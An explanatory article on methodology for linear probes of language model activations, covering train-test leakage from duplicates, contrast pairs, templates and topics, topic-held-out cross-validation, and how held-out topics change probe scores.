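# Controls for leakage and layer selection in linear probing of language model activations

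## What is a linear probe, and what is its score taken to show?

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activations, the vectors of numbers the network computes between input and output. They use it to test whether the activations carry information about a concept. For a language model, the concept might be whether a statement is true, whether a request is harmful or whether a text expresses envy. The model stays unchanged while they train the probe. If the probe sorts examples correctly, researchers usually conclude that the model encodes the concept.

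That conclusion can be wrong even when the accuracy is close to 100%. The probe may have learned the subject matter of the examples instead of the concept, or the researcher may have tried every layer and reported the one that happened to score best. The usual remedies are to keep whole topics out of the training data and to choose the layer by a rule that does not inflate the final score.

### From a text to a vector

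A language model cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector called its embedding. In Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, that vector has 4,096 numbers, and it then passes through 32 layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe this route as a residual stream: each layer reads the running vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. After layer ℓ, the activation of a token is therefore a sum:

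x(ℓ) = embedding + output of layer 1 + … + output of layer ℓ

Each layer's attention part moves information from one token's stream to another's, which is how the vector at the end of a sentence comes to depend on the sentence's beginning. Elhage and colleagues also note that information added by a layer stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it. Neighbouring layers therefore share much of their content.

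A text of twenty tokens yields twenty vectors at every layer, but the simplest probes need one vector per example. Many researchers use the last token's vector. In models of this kind, a token's vector can draw only on that token and those before it, so only the last one can reflect the whole text. The main alternative is to average the vectors of all tokens. Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) tried both in *What are They Thinking?*. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, found that averaging vectors scaled to the same length did substantially worse on their tasks than using the last token. Averaging can also obscure a single harmful sentence in a long input with thousands of harmless tokens.

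Either way, the researcher has a table for each layer, with one row per example, one column per dimension, and a label on each row that marks whether the concept is present.

### Two ways to fit a probe

The most common linear probe is logistic regression. It multiplies the activation x by a vector of weights w, adds a constant b, and squeezes the result into a number between 0 and 1:

p(x) = σ(w·x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

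The researcher reads p as the probability that the concept is present and usually takes anything above 0.5 as a yes. Fitting the probe means finding the w and b that make the cross-entropy loss as small as possible over the training examples, where y is 1 for a positive example and 0 for a negative one:

loss = −Σ ( y·log p(x) + (1 − y)·log(1 − p(x)) )

Most implementations add a penalty on large weights. Without it, the loss has no minimum when the probe can separate the training set perfectly, because scaling up a separating w always lowers the loss further.

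A difference-of-means probe involves no such search. The researcher averages the activations of the positive examples to get μ₊, averages the negative ones to get μ₋, and takes the vector from one to the other:

v = μ₊ − μ₋, score(x) = v·x

A natural cut-off is the score of the point halfway between the two averages. The two methods can give quite different directions, because logistic regression can put weight on any combination of dimensions that helps to divide the training examples, including small and accidental ones, whereas v reflects how the classes differ on average. Both methods are called "linear" because they separate yes from no with a flat boundary (a hyperplane, the counterpart in many dimensions of a straight line on a sheet of paper).

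### Scoring a probe

Accuracy is the share of examples that the probe labels correctly. It is easy to misread when one class is larger than the other. For example, Tillman and Mossing tested harassment probes on 149 positive and 373 negative passages, where a classifier that always answers no would be right 71% of the time.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids this problem. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counted as half. Chance is 0.5 and perfect ranking is 1. Suppose two positive examples score 0.9 and 0.4, and two negative ones score 0.6 and 0.1. The positive example scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. With a cut-off at 0.5, though, accuracy on the same examples is only 50%. Such a gap means the probe ranks examples better than its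 cut-off separates them.

Either measure can be computed on the training set (the examples used to fit the probe's weights) or on the test set (examples that played no part in the fitting). Many studies also set aside a validation set to choose settings such as the strength of the penalty. Abdelwahab and colleagues used 70% of their examples for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing.

When examples are scarce, a fixed test set leaves too few to train on, so researchers use k-fold cross-validation. They divide the data into k parts, called folds, train on all but one, test on the remaining one, and repeat until each fold has been the test set once. The reported score is the average over the k rounds. With 48 examples and six folds, each round trains on 40 examples and tests on 8.

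### Why a training score carries no information in high dimensions

*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) used 24 politically sensitive prompts and 24 controls, run through Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. Each of the 48 examples has an activation x of 4,096 numbers. A probe labels them all correctly if its weight vector w makes w·x equal +1 on every positive example and −1 on every negative one. These conditions are 48 linear equations in 4,096 unknowns, and they have infinitely many solutions as long as no activation is a linear combination of the others. This is true whatever the labels mean, so a probe can fit the examples perfectly even if their labels are assigned by coin toss.

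The information theorist Thomas Cover worked out the general rule in 1965. As *Injectivity of ReLU networks* (2023) restates it, the number of ways to label m points in n dimensions that some flat boundary through the origin can reproduce is

2 × ( C(m−1, 0) + C(m−1, 1) + … + C(m−1, n−1) )

where C(a, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from a. The formula holds for points in general position, meaning that no n or fewer of them are linearly dependent. For m = 48 and n = 4,096 the sum takes in every non-zero term and comes to 2^47. The total is 2^48, about 281 trillion, which is every possible labelling of 48 examples.

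Real activations need not be in general position. In *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, Häberle and Bölcskei (2026) point out that this assumption usually fails when data concentrate on a low-dimensional structure, and they prove that fewer labellings are then achievable. If the 48 activations all lay within a 20-dimensional subspace, Cover's formula would make only about 12% of labellings achievable. The input to the first layer is a more extreme case, because the last token's vector there is just its embedding. All texts that end in the same full stop therefore have the same vector, and no boundary can separate them. Abdelwahab and colleagues found accuracy close to 50% there, as expected.

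So we can't tell from the theorem alone what happens at a given layer of a given model. When Frank shuffled the labels, the probe still reached 100% on its training data from layer 3 of Qwen3-8B onward, but only about 50% in cross-validation.

Even a large dataset may not prevent a linear probe from fitting random labels. Cover's result implies a separation capacity of twice the dimension, or 8,192 examples for 4,096 dimensions. Beyond that number, a linear probe cannot fit most labellings. The four datasets of Abdelwahab and colleagues, on ambition, investigation, democracy and envy, are large by the standards of this field, but two of them leave fewer than 8,192 examples for training (about 5,800 for investigation and 7,200 for democracy). If those activations were in general position, a linear probe could fit most random labellings of them without error.

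One remedy is to reduce the number of dimensions in the vectors before fitting the probe. Abdelwahab and colleagues did this with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the data vary most, and still got good accuracy from probes with fewer than 80 weights. The capacity of such small probes is a much weaker explanation for their accuracy. The more common remedy is to score the probe only on examples it was not trained on.

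### Where probing came from and what it is for

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a survey of the method and its critics, traces probing to two 2015 papers, in which Köhn and Gupta and colleagues separately trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. The name comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), in which Alain and Bengio fitted a separate linear classifier at each layer of image recognition models. They compared the probes to thermometers that take the temperature at many points without disturbing what they measure. In one of these models, ResNet-50, the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block measured.

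Alain and Bengio warned that with too many dimensions a probe can fit random labels, which makes its measurements meaningless, and they suggested reducing the number of features. They also reported that in a small network for recognising handwritten digits, probes on the layers brought the error down from 8% to 2% before the network had been trained. Random layers can make a property easier for a probe to detect, so a good probe score does not by itself show that the property was learned in training. Belinkov describes later work that uses randomised models as a baseline for this reason.

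By 2026 probes were being used in products as well as in analysis. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report on probes at Google DeepMind that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed probes that now run in the public versions of Gemini. The model computes its activations anyway, so a probe adds almost nothing to the cost of running it, whereas a second language model that reads every request could double that cost. They stress that probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones. Abdelwahab and colleagues use probes in a more exploratory way, applying one after every word of a story to track how the score for a concept such as ambition rises and falls.

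### Separable, encoded, used

Belinkov observes that researchers have read good probe scores as signs of the quality, readability or extractability of information, often without defining these terms. People tend to mix up three claims when they interpret a single accuracy figure, and separating these claims removes much of the confusion.

The classes are *separable* if some flat boundary has all the positive training examples on one side and all the negative ones on the other. A training accuracy of 100% proves that they are. But with 48 examples in 4,096 dimensions, such a boundary would probably exist however the examples were labeled, so finding one shows very little.

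The claim that the model *encodes* the concept extends to texts outside the dataset. It means that activations vary with the concept regularly enough that a boundary fitted to some examples also separates others. Only a score on new examples can support this claim, and those examples must not share the training data's incidental correlations with the concept. If every harmful prompt in a dataset is about weapons and every harmless one is about cooking, a probe that only detects weapons will score well on any test set drawn from that dataset.

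A probe's score cannot establish that the model *uses* the concept, because that is a causal claim. The researcher fits the probe after the model is trained, and nothing in the procedure checks whether the model's output depends on the information the probe found. Testing that requires changing the activations and seeing whether the output changes.

The experiments that Belinkov reviews give mixed evidence on whether a model uses the information a probe finds. Giulianelli and colleagues (2018) used a probe for grammatical number to adjust a language model's activations, and the model became better at making verbs agree with their subjects. Elazar and colleagues (2021) removed properties such as parts of speech from the activations and found that removing a property with a high probe score did not necessarily make the model much worse at predicting words. Activations can evidently contain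 information that the model uses little for the task being tested.

Most probing papers make the middle claim, that the model encodes the concept. The score they use to support it depends heavily on two choices the researcher makes.

A probe's score can depend on how the examples are divided between training and test sets. Tillman and Mossing's data had several answers to each question, so a random division would have put many questions in both sets. They instead kept all the answers to a question in the same set. The same issue arises with whole topics. If prompts about a handful of political subjects are divided at random, the probe is trained on some prompts about Tiananmen Square and tested on others.

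Researchers also have to choose which layer to report. Llama-3-8B has 33 places to fit a probe, counting the embeddings. Kramár and colleagues fixed one layer near the middle of the model, Abdelwahab and colleagues plotted the accuracy at every layer, and Tillman and Mossing treated the layer as a setting to tune. An accuracy of 90% is stronger evidence if the layer was fixed in advance than if it was picked as the best of 33.

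## How does leakage arise, and how does holding out whole topics prevent it?

A random split keeps any one example from appearing in both the training set and the test set, but similar examples can still end up in both. Fifty statements about Paris share names, landmarks and phrasing, so what the probe learns from those in the training set can help or mislead it on those in the test set. Leakage occurs when training and test data share information that changes the score and would be absent in the situation the claim is about.

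### How related examples end up on both sides

The simplest form of leakage is the repetition of training items in the test set. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, examined 17 datasets used to test whether models such as BERT encode grammar. They counted the test items that also occur in the training data, always with the same label. In one part-of-speech dataset, these items made up 98% of the test set, so a lookup table would have solved nearly all of it. In 11 of the 17 datasets, removing such items lowered accuracy more for probes on models with random weights than for probes on trained models, so repetition had hidden part of the difference between the two.

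Near-duplicates are harder to spot. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) describes probes on the vectors for tokens in the vocabulary of Pythia-160M, a small open model. Many of these tokens are variants of the same word that differ only in capitalization or a leading space. Under a random split, 37% of the positive test tokens had a variant in the training set. Keeping all variants of a word on the same side of the split lowered the median balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on positives and negatives) only from 0.874 to 0.841. But one category of words fell to 0.500, which is chance, so its earlier above-chance score had come entirely from variants.

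Neighbouring positions in a long sequence can be near-duplicates too. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026), the probes predict a quantity that changes slowly from one token to the next. For Qwen3.5-9B on one sequence where that quantity changes especially slowly, the probe explained 88% of the variance under a random split, but only 64% when trained on an early stretch of the sequence and tested on the rest. The median over all 240 combinations of model and process fell from 98.6% to 97.0%, so individual results can depend heavily on leakage even when the median barely changes.

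Duplicate activations can cause leakage. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) ran a control on two models fine-tuned on random data unrelated to honesty. A probe should have performed at chance, but the AUROC was close to 1.0. Zolfaghari traced this to activation vectors that were identical bit for bit and appeared in both the training and test folds, and fixed it by keeping each cluster of duplicates in a single fold.

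Contrast pairs are deliberately created near-duplicates: two texts that differ in one respect, such as a name or a final sentence, and carry opposite labels. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) used pairs of replies to the same request, one of which a person had preferred. One of its probes was trained on the difference Δ between the two activations, and each pair gave two rows, Δ with one label and −Δ with the other. Since w·(−Δ) = −(w·Δ) for probe weights w, a probe that fits Δ in training gets −Δ right in the test without having learned anything general. This probe scored 84.5% in the first version of the study and 61.5% in the corrected version, which keeps pairs together and no longer cuts off the ends of long texts.

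Templates produce similar overlaps on a larger scale. The dataset in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) consists of 340 contexts, most of them built by putting 44 professions into five sentence frames. Each context appears with contrasting markers such as "man" and "woman". Under a random split, the same profession in the same frame could appear in both the training and test data, so the researchers kept all versions of each context in the same fold.

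Shared templates do not always inflate a score. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) reports probes that detect errors planted in worked solutions. Keeping all variants of a base problem in the same fold changed the AUROC by at most 0.003 in each of five models. The original scores were close to 1 and could have fallen a lot, so this is good evidence that template overlap did not produce them.

Topics are the broadest kind of group. Statements about one topic share vocabulary, so their activations tend to be similar. If the label also varies by topic, the probe can use the topic in place of the concept. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) describes this problem in essays by language learners. Examiners set different essay questions at different levels, so a probe for proficiency may only need to recognise the question. *CG-Probes* (Řeháček, Dušek and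 colleagues, 2026) gives another example, from questions that cancer patients type into a hospital's search box. Queries about liver metastases are easy to tell apart from queries about parking, and a probe for medical urgency could do well on that difference alone.

The last route is preprocessing, which can cause leakage even when no examples resemble each other. Before fitting a probe, researchers often rescale each dimension to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, or reduce the number of dimensions. If they compute the means or principal components on the full dataset, the test examples affect the training inputs. The harm is usually small if the step ignores the labels, but it can be severe if the step uses them. Suppose a researcher with 48 examples keeps only the dimensions that correlate best with the label across all 48. Among 4,096 dimensions of pure noise, the best one will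 have a correlation of about 0.5 with labels assigned by coin toss. It will also look useful on the test set, because the researcher used the test examples to choose it.

### A probe that reads only the topic

A small calculation shows how much a topic can contribute. A hypothetical dataset has ten topics with 100 statements each. Each of the five topics in group A has 80 positive and 20 negative statements. Each of the five in group B has 20 positive and 80 negative. The dataset looks balanced overall, with 500 positive and 500 negative statements.

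Now suppose the activations reflect nothing except the topic, so every statement about topic k has the same activation t_k. Each topic in A supplies 80 of the 500 positive statements and 20 of the 500 negative ones. Its vector therefore has a weight of 0.16 in the positive average and 0.04 in the negative average. For B it is the other way round, and the difference-of-means direction is

v = μ₊ − μ₋ = 0.12 × (sum of the five A vectors − sum of the five B vectors)

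If the ten vectors have similar lengths and are roughly perpendicular to each other, v·t_k is positive for every topic in A and negative for every topic in B. The probe therefore classifies all statements in A as positive and all statements in B as negative, and is right 80% of the time. A random split leaves the label proportions within each topic nearly unchanged, so the test accuracy is also about 80%, even though the activations contain no information about the concept.

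Nothing the probe has learned helps it classify statements on an eleventh topic. If the new topic's vector is perpendicular to the other ten, its score falls near the cut-off, and which side it falls on is largely chance. All 100 statements then get the same answer. If 80 of them are positive, the accuracy is either 80% or 20%, and it averages about 50% over many new topics.

AUROC does not help here if the researcher computes it over all test statements together. A random positive statement comes from A with probability 0.8 and a random negative one from B with probability 0.8, so the positive statement scores higher in 64% of pairs and ties in 32%. Counting ties as half gives an AUROC of 0.80. Within each topic, all statements have the same score, so the AUROC is 0.5. Computing AUROC separately for each topic would show, even on a random split, that this probe cannot distinguish positive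 from negative statements within a topic.

Řeháček and colleagues saw something close to this in real data. For two urgency scales, they built directions from pairs of queries on the same topic, one urgent and one not, so that subtracting one from the other cancels most of the topic. For a third scale, which grades how sensitive a subject is, they lacked such pairs and, for 82% of the highly sensitive queries, had to subtract the average of all queries graded low instead. Topic membership then accounted for 81% of the variance in the probe's scores, compared with 12% and 22% for the two urgency scales. Some of this dependence on topic is unavoidable because sensitivity is a property of the subject, but they conclude that the probe had mainly learned to separate clinical from administrative queries.

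### Why balanced topics are not enough

If every topic has 50 positive and 50 negative statements, the topic vectors cancel out of v, and knowing the topic no longer helps to guess the label. But a probe can still learn a separate rule for each topic.

Suppose each topic has its own surface cue. True statements about cities might tend to name famous places, while true statements about chemical elements might tend to contain a number. Write c_k for the vector that the cue adds to the activations in topic k:

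x = t_k + c_k for positive statements, x = t_k − c_k for negative ones

If these vectors are all perpendicular to each other, the single weight vector w = c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₀ gives w·x = |c_k|² for every positive statement about topic k and −|c_k|² for every negative one, so it classifies all ten topics perfectly. A linear probe has only one set of weights, but in a space of 4,096 dimensions that set can easily combine ten unrelated rules.

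This probe gets 100% accuracy on a random split. It also gets an AUROC of 1 within each of the ten topics, so scoring them separately does not reveal the problem. Testing on an eleventh topic does reveal it. The new topic's cue c₁₁ is perpendicular to w, so positive and negative statements both score 0 and the AUROC is 0.5. We can only tell the ten rules apart from a general one by testing on topics left out of training. Even this test does not detect a cue that is the same in every topic, such as text length.

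### Scores below chance

Leakage can inflate a probe's accuracy, but it can also push it far below 0.5. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (Yen, 2026), a probe had to tell whether a passage contradicts what Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct would answer from memory. Each question appeared in the training data twice, once with a passage that agrees and once with a passage that has another name in place of the answer. At layer 8, accuracy on held-out rows was 0.244 when Yen split the rows at random and 0.56 when Yen kept both versions of each example on the same side of the split.

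This happens because most test rows have an almost identical partner in the training set with the opposite label. Suppose the training row has activation x, and the probe has fitted it so that w·x = 1, a confident yes. Its partner in the test set has activation x + d, where d is the small difference between the two versions, so the partner's score is 1 + w·d. The right answer is no, and the probe gives it only if w·d is below −1. When the activations carry little information about the concept, w·d stays small and the test row gets its partner's label, which is always wrong. The accuracy of 0.56 without leakage suggests that layer 8 carries little such information. The concept is much easier to read at the best layer, where the split by example gives about 0.88. Yen therefore warns against using scores from a leaky split to compare layers.

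Kirin saw the same effect with a probe that judged each reply separately, which scored 21.75% in the first version of the study. The random split had put the partners of 74% of the test replies into the training set. A probe that got all of those test replies wrong and guessed on the rest would score 13%, so copying the partner's label explains much of the low score. When the split kept pairs together, the corrected probe scored 54.9%. The first version had treated the low score as evidence that the model stores preference only as a comparison between two replies. Kirin has since withdrawn that evidence.

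Scores can drop below chance even without pairs or duplicates. Suppose a dataset has ten statements about Peru, five true and five false, and two chosen at random go to the test set. If both are false, the training set has five true statements and three false ones. A probe that relies only on the word "Peru" then learns to answer "true" and gets both test statements wrong. If both are true, it learns to answer "false" and again gets both wrong. If one is true and one is false, the training set is balanced and the probe's expected accuracy is 50%. The two test statements have the same label in 4 of 9 cases, so the expected accuracy overall is 5/9 × 50%, or about 28%.

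This happens because the full dataset is exactly balanced, so a surplus of one label in the training set means a shortage of that label in the test set. The effect shrinks as the number of statements per topic grows. With 100 statements on a topic, 20 of them in the test set, the same probe would get about 42% accuracy.

Holding out one topic at a time can create this problem at the level of topics. In the ten-topic example with unbalanced labels, removing a topic in group A leaves four topics with mostly positive statements and five with mostly negative ones, so only 420 of the 900 training statements are positive. A probe that has learned nothing applicable to the held-out topic, and defaults to the more common training label, will label all 100 of its statements negative and be right on 20. Removing a topic in group B makes positive the more common training label, and the probe is again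 right on only 20 statements, so accuracy is 20% in all ten rounds. Holding out one topic from each group together keeps the training labels balanced and avoids the bias.

A small difference between a random and a grouped split does not prove that nothing leaked, because leakage can raise or lower accuracy. *The Neighbour's Label* (2026) shows this for a related task, in which language models predict the kind of move that comes next in a dialogue. Giving Mistral labelled examples from the same dialogue lowered its accuracy by 3.8 percentage points on one collection of dialogues and raised it by 2.0 on another. A neighbouring example's label helps when the speaker continues with the same kind of move and misleads when the speaker changes to a different one, so the two effects partly cancel in the average.

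### Splitting by topic, step by step

A topic-held-out evaluation takes five steps.

1. Define the topics before running any probe. A researcher who has seen the scores can merge or divide topics until the result looks right, even without meaning to.

2. Balance the labels within each topic, by dropping surplus examples or writing new ones. This stops the probe from using the topic as a stand-in for the label.

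3. Assign whole topics to folds. In grouped k-fold cross-validation, each fold contains several complete topics. In leave-one-topic-out, each fold is a single topic, so there are as many rounds as topics. Then count the topics that appear on both sides of each split. The count has to be zero.

4. Fit everything inside the training folds, including the scaling, the principal components and the probe itself, and apply it unchanged to the test fold. Choices such as the strength of the penalty or the layer need a further split by topic within the training folds.

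5. Score each held-out topic separately, and report the individual scores as well as their average.

Holding out whole topics keeps pairs and template variants from the same topic together, but overlaps between topics need to be handled separately. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), a study of how models assign causes and responsibility, ran its Chinese and English scenarios separately because a translation of a held-out scenario could otherwise have ended up in the training data.

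The third step is hard when topics differ in size or in their share of positive examples. GroupKFold, a widely used function, keeps groups together but ignores the labels, so one fold may be mostly positive and another mostly negative. *Gate AI* (2026), an evaluation of filters that block attacks on language models, measures leakage as the gap between results on an ordinary split and a grouped one. An earlier version used GroupKFold, so the gap reflected both leakage and uneven folds. The current version uses StratifiedGroupKFold, which also tries to keep label proportions equal across folds.

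Researchers can also write their own assignment rule. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) shuffles the groups, sorts them by number of positive examples and by size, and places them one at a time to keep the numbers of examples, positives and groups as even as possible across folds. The positives are prompts on which a model failed. These prompts differ between models, so the folds do too. Comparing two models on identical folds therefore requires choosing one assignment in advance and using it for both.

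*READER* (2026) illustrates the fourth step. Its probes identify which of 100 sources wrote a response. The dataset has 500 prompts with 100 responses each, and all responses to a prompt stay in one fold. In each round, the researchers compute the scaling and fit the probe on the 40,000 responses to 400 prompts before applying both to the 10,000 responses to the other 100 prompts.

*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* gives a simple example to follow for the fifth step. Its vignettes fall into eight scenario types. Each round trains a probe on seven types and tests it on the eighth. The summary score is the unweighted average of the eight balanced accuracies, so each type counts equally regardless of size. Pooling the predictions from all rounds into one AUROC is riskier because it compares scores from different probes, which may have different scales and cut-offs.

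### Topics by design and topics by clustering

The eight scenario types and the 340 contexts in the bias study were part of their datasets from the start. Topics of this kind have a clear meaning, so if a probe trained on seven scenario types works on the eighth, readers can judge how different the eighth is from the rest. But designed datasets often have few topics, and their author may have written all of them in the same style.

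Collections of real text rarely come with topic labels. Řeháček and colleagues grouped 79,658 Czech search queries with BERTopic, a program that clusters texts by the similarity of their embeddings. They kept 861 of the resulting 1,889 clusters for training and 134 for the benchmark, placing each cluster entirely in one set. Sorting that many queries by hand would have been impractical, and hundreds of clusters cover far more variety than eight scenario types.

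Clustering can divide one subject into two groups, such as questions about nausea and questions about vomiting after chemotherapy. If one group goes into the training set and the other into the test set, that subject hasn't been held out. The clusters also depend on the embeddings used to form them. Řeháček and colleagues clustered with a smaller relative of one of the four embedding models they later probed, so for that model the topics were not fully independent of the representation being tested.

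Very small groups cause a different problem. *Gate AI* points out that if no two examples share a group, a grouped split is the same as a random one, so comparing the two can't reveal leakage. A paper that reports a grouped split should therefore give the number of groups and their sizes. Reading examples from a few pairs of neighbouring clusters on opposite sides of the split would show whether the boundaries make sense. Where there is doubt, researchers can hold out larger units. The study of learner essays, for example, withheld entire corpora, each with its own essay questions.

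### The number of topics limits precision

Suppose leave-one-topic-out gives an average accuracy of 75% over ten topics with 100 statements each. If we treat the 1,000 answers as independent, the standard error is

√(0.75 × 0.25 / 1000) ≈ 0.014

The answers are not independent, because a probe that works on one statement about a topic will tend to work on the others. For a claim about new topics, the unit that counts is the topic. If the ten accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.12, the standard error of their average is

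0.12 / √10 ≈ 0.038

The standard error is almost three times as large as it would be if the 1,000 answers were independent. The 95% confidence interval is 66% to 84%, rather than 72% to 78%. For estimating accuracy on new topics, the 1,000 statements provide about as much information as 130 independent ones.

Adding statements to the same topics barely reduces the standard error. Part of the spread between topics is noise from testing only 100 statements in each, but even with unlimited statements the standard error would be about 0.035. Reducing it to 0.014 would take 77 topics. These figures are slightly optimistic because any two training sets share eight topics, so the ten scores are not fully independent.

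Instead of relying on a formula, researchers can use a bootstrap, which recomputes the score on many resampled versions of the test data. The resampling has to draw whole groups. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), Kirin resamples questions rather than individual answers, because several answers to one question tend to be right or wrong together. Drawing groups matters little when the groups are tiny. Yen had 67 positive examples from 63 people's biographies, and resampling by person gave an interval of 0.866 to 0.939, compared with 0.863 to 0.940 when the grouping was ignored. Drawing groups would make a large difference with 100 statements per topic.

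### Can a grouped split be too strict?

In *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017) compared two ways of testing classifiers that diagnose patients from wearable sensors. Record-wise validation divides measurements at random between the training and test sets, while subject-wise validation keeps all of a person's measurements in the same set.

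An example with four imaginary people shows the difference between subject-wise and record-wise tests. Two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and two with Parkinson's disease walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Walking speed is a poor guide to the disease here, so a subject-wise test, which uses people the classifier has not seen, gives an accuracy of roughly 50%. A record-wise test gives 100%, because the classifier has already seen nine of each person's ten recordings and only has to match the speed to a known diagnosis.

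The gap was also large in real data. On smartphone recordings of people doing six everyday activities, the record-wise error was about 2% even with only two people in the dataset. The subject-wise error was 27% with two people and fell to 7–9% with thirty. In a simulation, where Saeb and colleagues could generate new people to check against, the subject-wise estimate was closer to the true error. They also reviewed 62 published studies, 28 of which had used record-wise validation. The median error was 5.6% in those studies and 13% in the subject-wise ones.

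Max Little, one of the paper's reviewers, disagreed with the remedy. *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017) sets out both sides. Little mainly argues that cross-validation assumes training and test data come from the same distribution, and that leaving a person out breaks this assumption if each person's measurements form a separate cluster. The classifier isn't trained on part of the pattern it needs, so it underfits and its score is too low. With few people, the scores also vary widely from person to person. If all the healthy people in a study are younger than the patients, leaving people out doesn't remove age as a confound.

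Saeb and colleagues replied that a diagnostic tool will be used on new patients, so it has to be tested on new patients. Otherwise a classifier could appear to diagnose Parkinson's disease from the length of someone's nose. Gaël Varoquaux, the other reviewer, also thought that the intended use should determine the test. A tool for diagnosing new people should be tested on people who were not in its training data, while a tool that follows one patient over time should be tested on that patient's later measurements. He warned against very small test sets and recommended holding out 10% to 20% of the data in each round.

 

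Little's argument about distributions is correct when the goal is to predict how a classifier will do on further measurements from the same people, and record-wise validation works well for that. For new people, the mismatch between one person and the next is part of the difficulty, so a test that removes it gives the wrong answer. The same holds for probes. A random split is appropriate if a company wants to monitor requests on ten known subjects and nothing else, as long as duplicates and pairs stay together. If a paper claims that a model encodes truth in general, the test has to include subjects absent from the probe's training data.

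Little's point about underfitting does apply here. A probe trained on nine topics has less varied training data than the final probe, which can use all ten, so leave-one-topic-out tends to underestimate the final probe's accuracy somewhat. The fall from 27% to 9% in the activity data shows how much adding groups can matter when there are few. Researchers can check for this by training on three, six and nine topics and seeing whether accuracy on held-out topics is still rising.

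Some researchers recommend running both kinds of split. *Whole blood gene expression within days after total-body irradiation*, a study of 24 minipigs with three blood samples each, calls this the best current practice, arguing that record-wise validation overestimates performance and subject-wise validation underestimates it. The comparison is useful, but the true value does not always lie between the two scores. For Yen's probe at layer 8 and Kirin's probe on single replies, the row-level score was more than 30 percentage points lower than the score from the other split.

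The held-out group can also be a fine-tuned model instead of a topic. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) fine-tuned 20 copies of Qwen3-8B to keep a secret word, with four copies for each of five words. Linear probes identified the word from the activations almost perfectly, even when the conversation was about something else. But examples from the same copy appeared in several folds, so the probes may have identified the individual copy rather than the word. Bersia and Gaintseva therefore claim only that each copy carries a reliable signature associated with its word. To show that a probe can identify the word in a newly fine-tuned model, they would have to hold out entire copies and train the probe on other copies with the same word.

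## How much do probe scores change when whole topics are held out?

Scores change by anywhere from almost nothing to more than 20 points, depending heavily on what the probe has to predict. *Dive into the Chasm* (Waldis, Hou and Gurevych, 2024) made an early systematic comparison. Its main dataset has 25,492 arguments on eight topics, such as gun control, nuclear energy and marijuana legalization, each labelled as for, against or neutral.

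They trained linear probes on these texts to predict a word's part of speech, the grammatical relation between two words (dependency parsing), the type of a named entity (such as a person or an organisation), and the argument's stance. They ran every probe on a random split and on a split in which each topic falls in exactly one of three test folds. Both splits had the same number of training examples, so lower scores on new topics can't be due to less training data.

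Their measure is macro F1, on a scale from 0 to 100. The F1 score of a class is the harmonic mean of the share of the probe's answers for that class that are right and the share of the class's examples that it finds. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of these scores over all classes. The table gives averages over seven small language models and GloVe, an older method that assigns each word one fixed vector. The last column comes from a second dataset of 51,284 tweets on five financial topics.

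| Task | Random split | Topics held out | Change | Change on financial tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 65.9 | 65.4 | −0.5 | −0.7 |
| Dependency parsing | 29.3 | 28.1 | −1.2 | −0.3 |
| Named entities | 46.3 | 41.8 | −4.5 | −0.9 |
| Stance | 52.9 | 41.9 | −11.0 | −9.5 |

The score of a part-of-speech probe drops little when the topic changes, because "the" is an article in every debate. The score of a stance probe can drop more, because the probe can learn phrases typical of people who oppose gun control, and these don't help it classify stances on nuclear energy.

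Larger models lost more on new topics. The score for stance on Llama-2 13B, an open model from Meta, fell from 66.8 on the random split to 44.2. Guessing among three labels would score about 33, so the probe lost roughly two-thirds of its advantage over guessing. Llama-2 was 12 points ahead of ALBERT, which has about a thousandth as many parameters, on the random split, but ALBERT was slightly ahead on new topics, with 45.9. Two versions of Pythia 12B scored almost the same on the random split, 66.1 for the one trained on data without duplicates and 65.2 for the other, but they scored 50.4 and 41.6 on new topics.

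Individual models varied widely around the stance averages, so one model's drop doesn't reliably predict another's. On the arguments, ELECTRA lost 3.5 points and BART lost 16.4. On the tweets, ALBERT's score fell from 57.3 to 32.8, while RoBERTa and ELECTRA scored slightly higher on new topics.

Fine-tuned models also score lower on new topics. Waldis and colleagues fine-tuned five of the small models on stance, which changes the model itself. These averaged 66.3 on the random split and 56.3 on new topics, a drop of 10 points, compared with 13 for probes on the same five models. Much of the difficulty with either method seems to come from learning stance from only a few debates.

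### Is unfamiliar vocabulary the cause?

By a rough estimate, the new words that come with new topics explain only about 1 point of the drop in named entity scores. Waldis and colleagues separated test items that had occurred in the training data from those that had not. By one of their counts, the share of new named entities rose from 35% on the random split to 49% on the topic split. On either split, probes scored about 7 points lower on new names than on familiar ones. The estimate multiplies that gap by the 14-percentage-point increase in new names, and it is rough because macro F1 is not a simple average over items.

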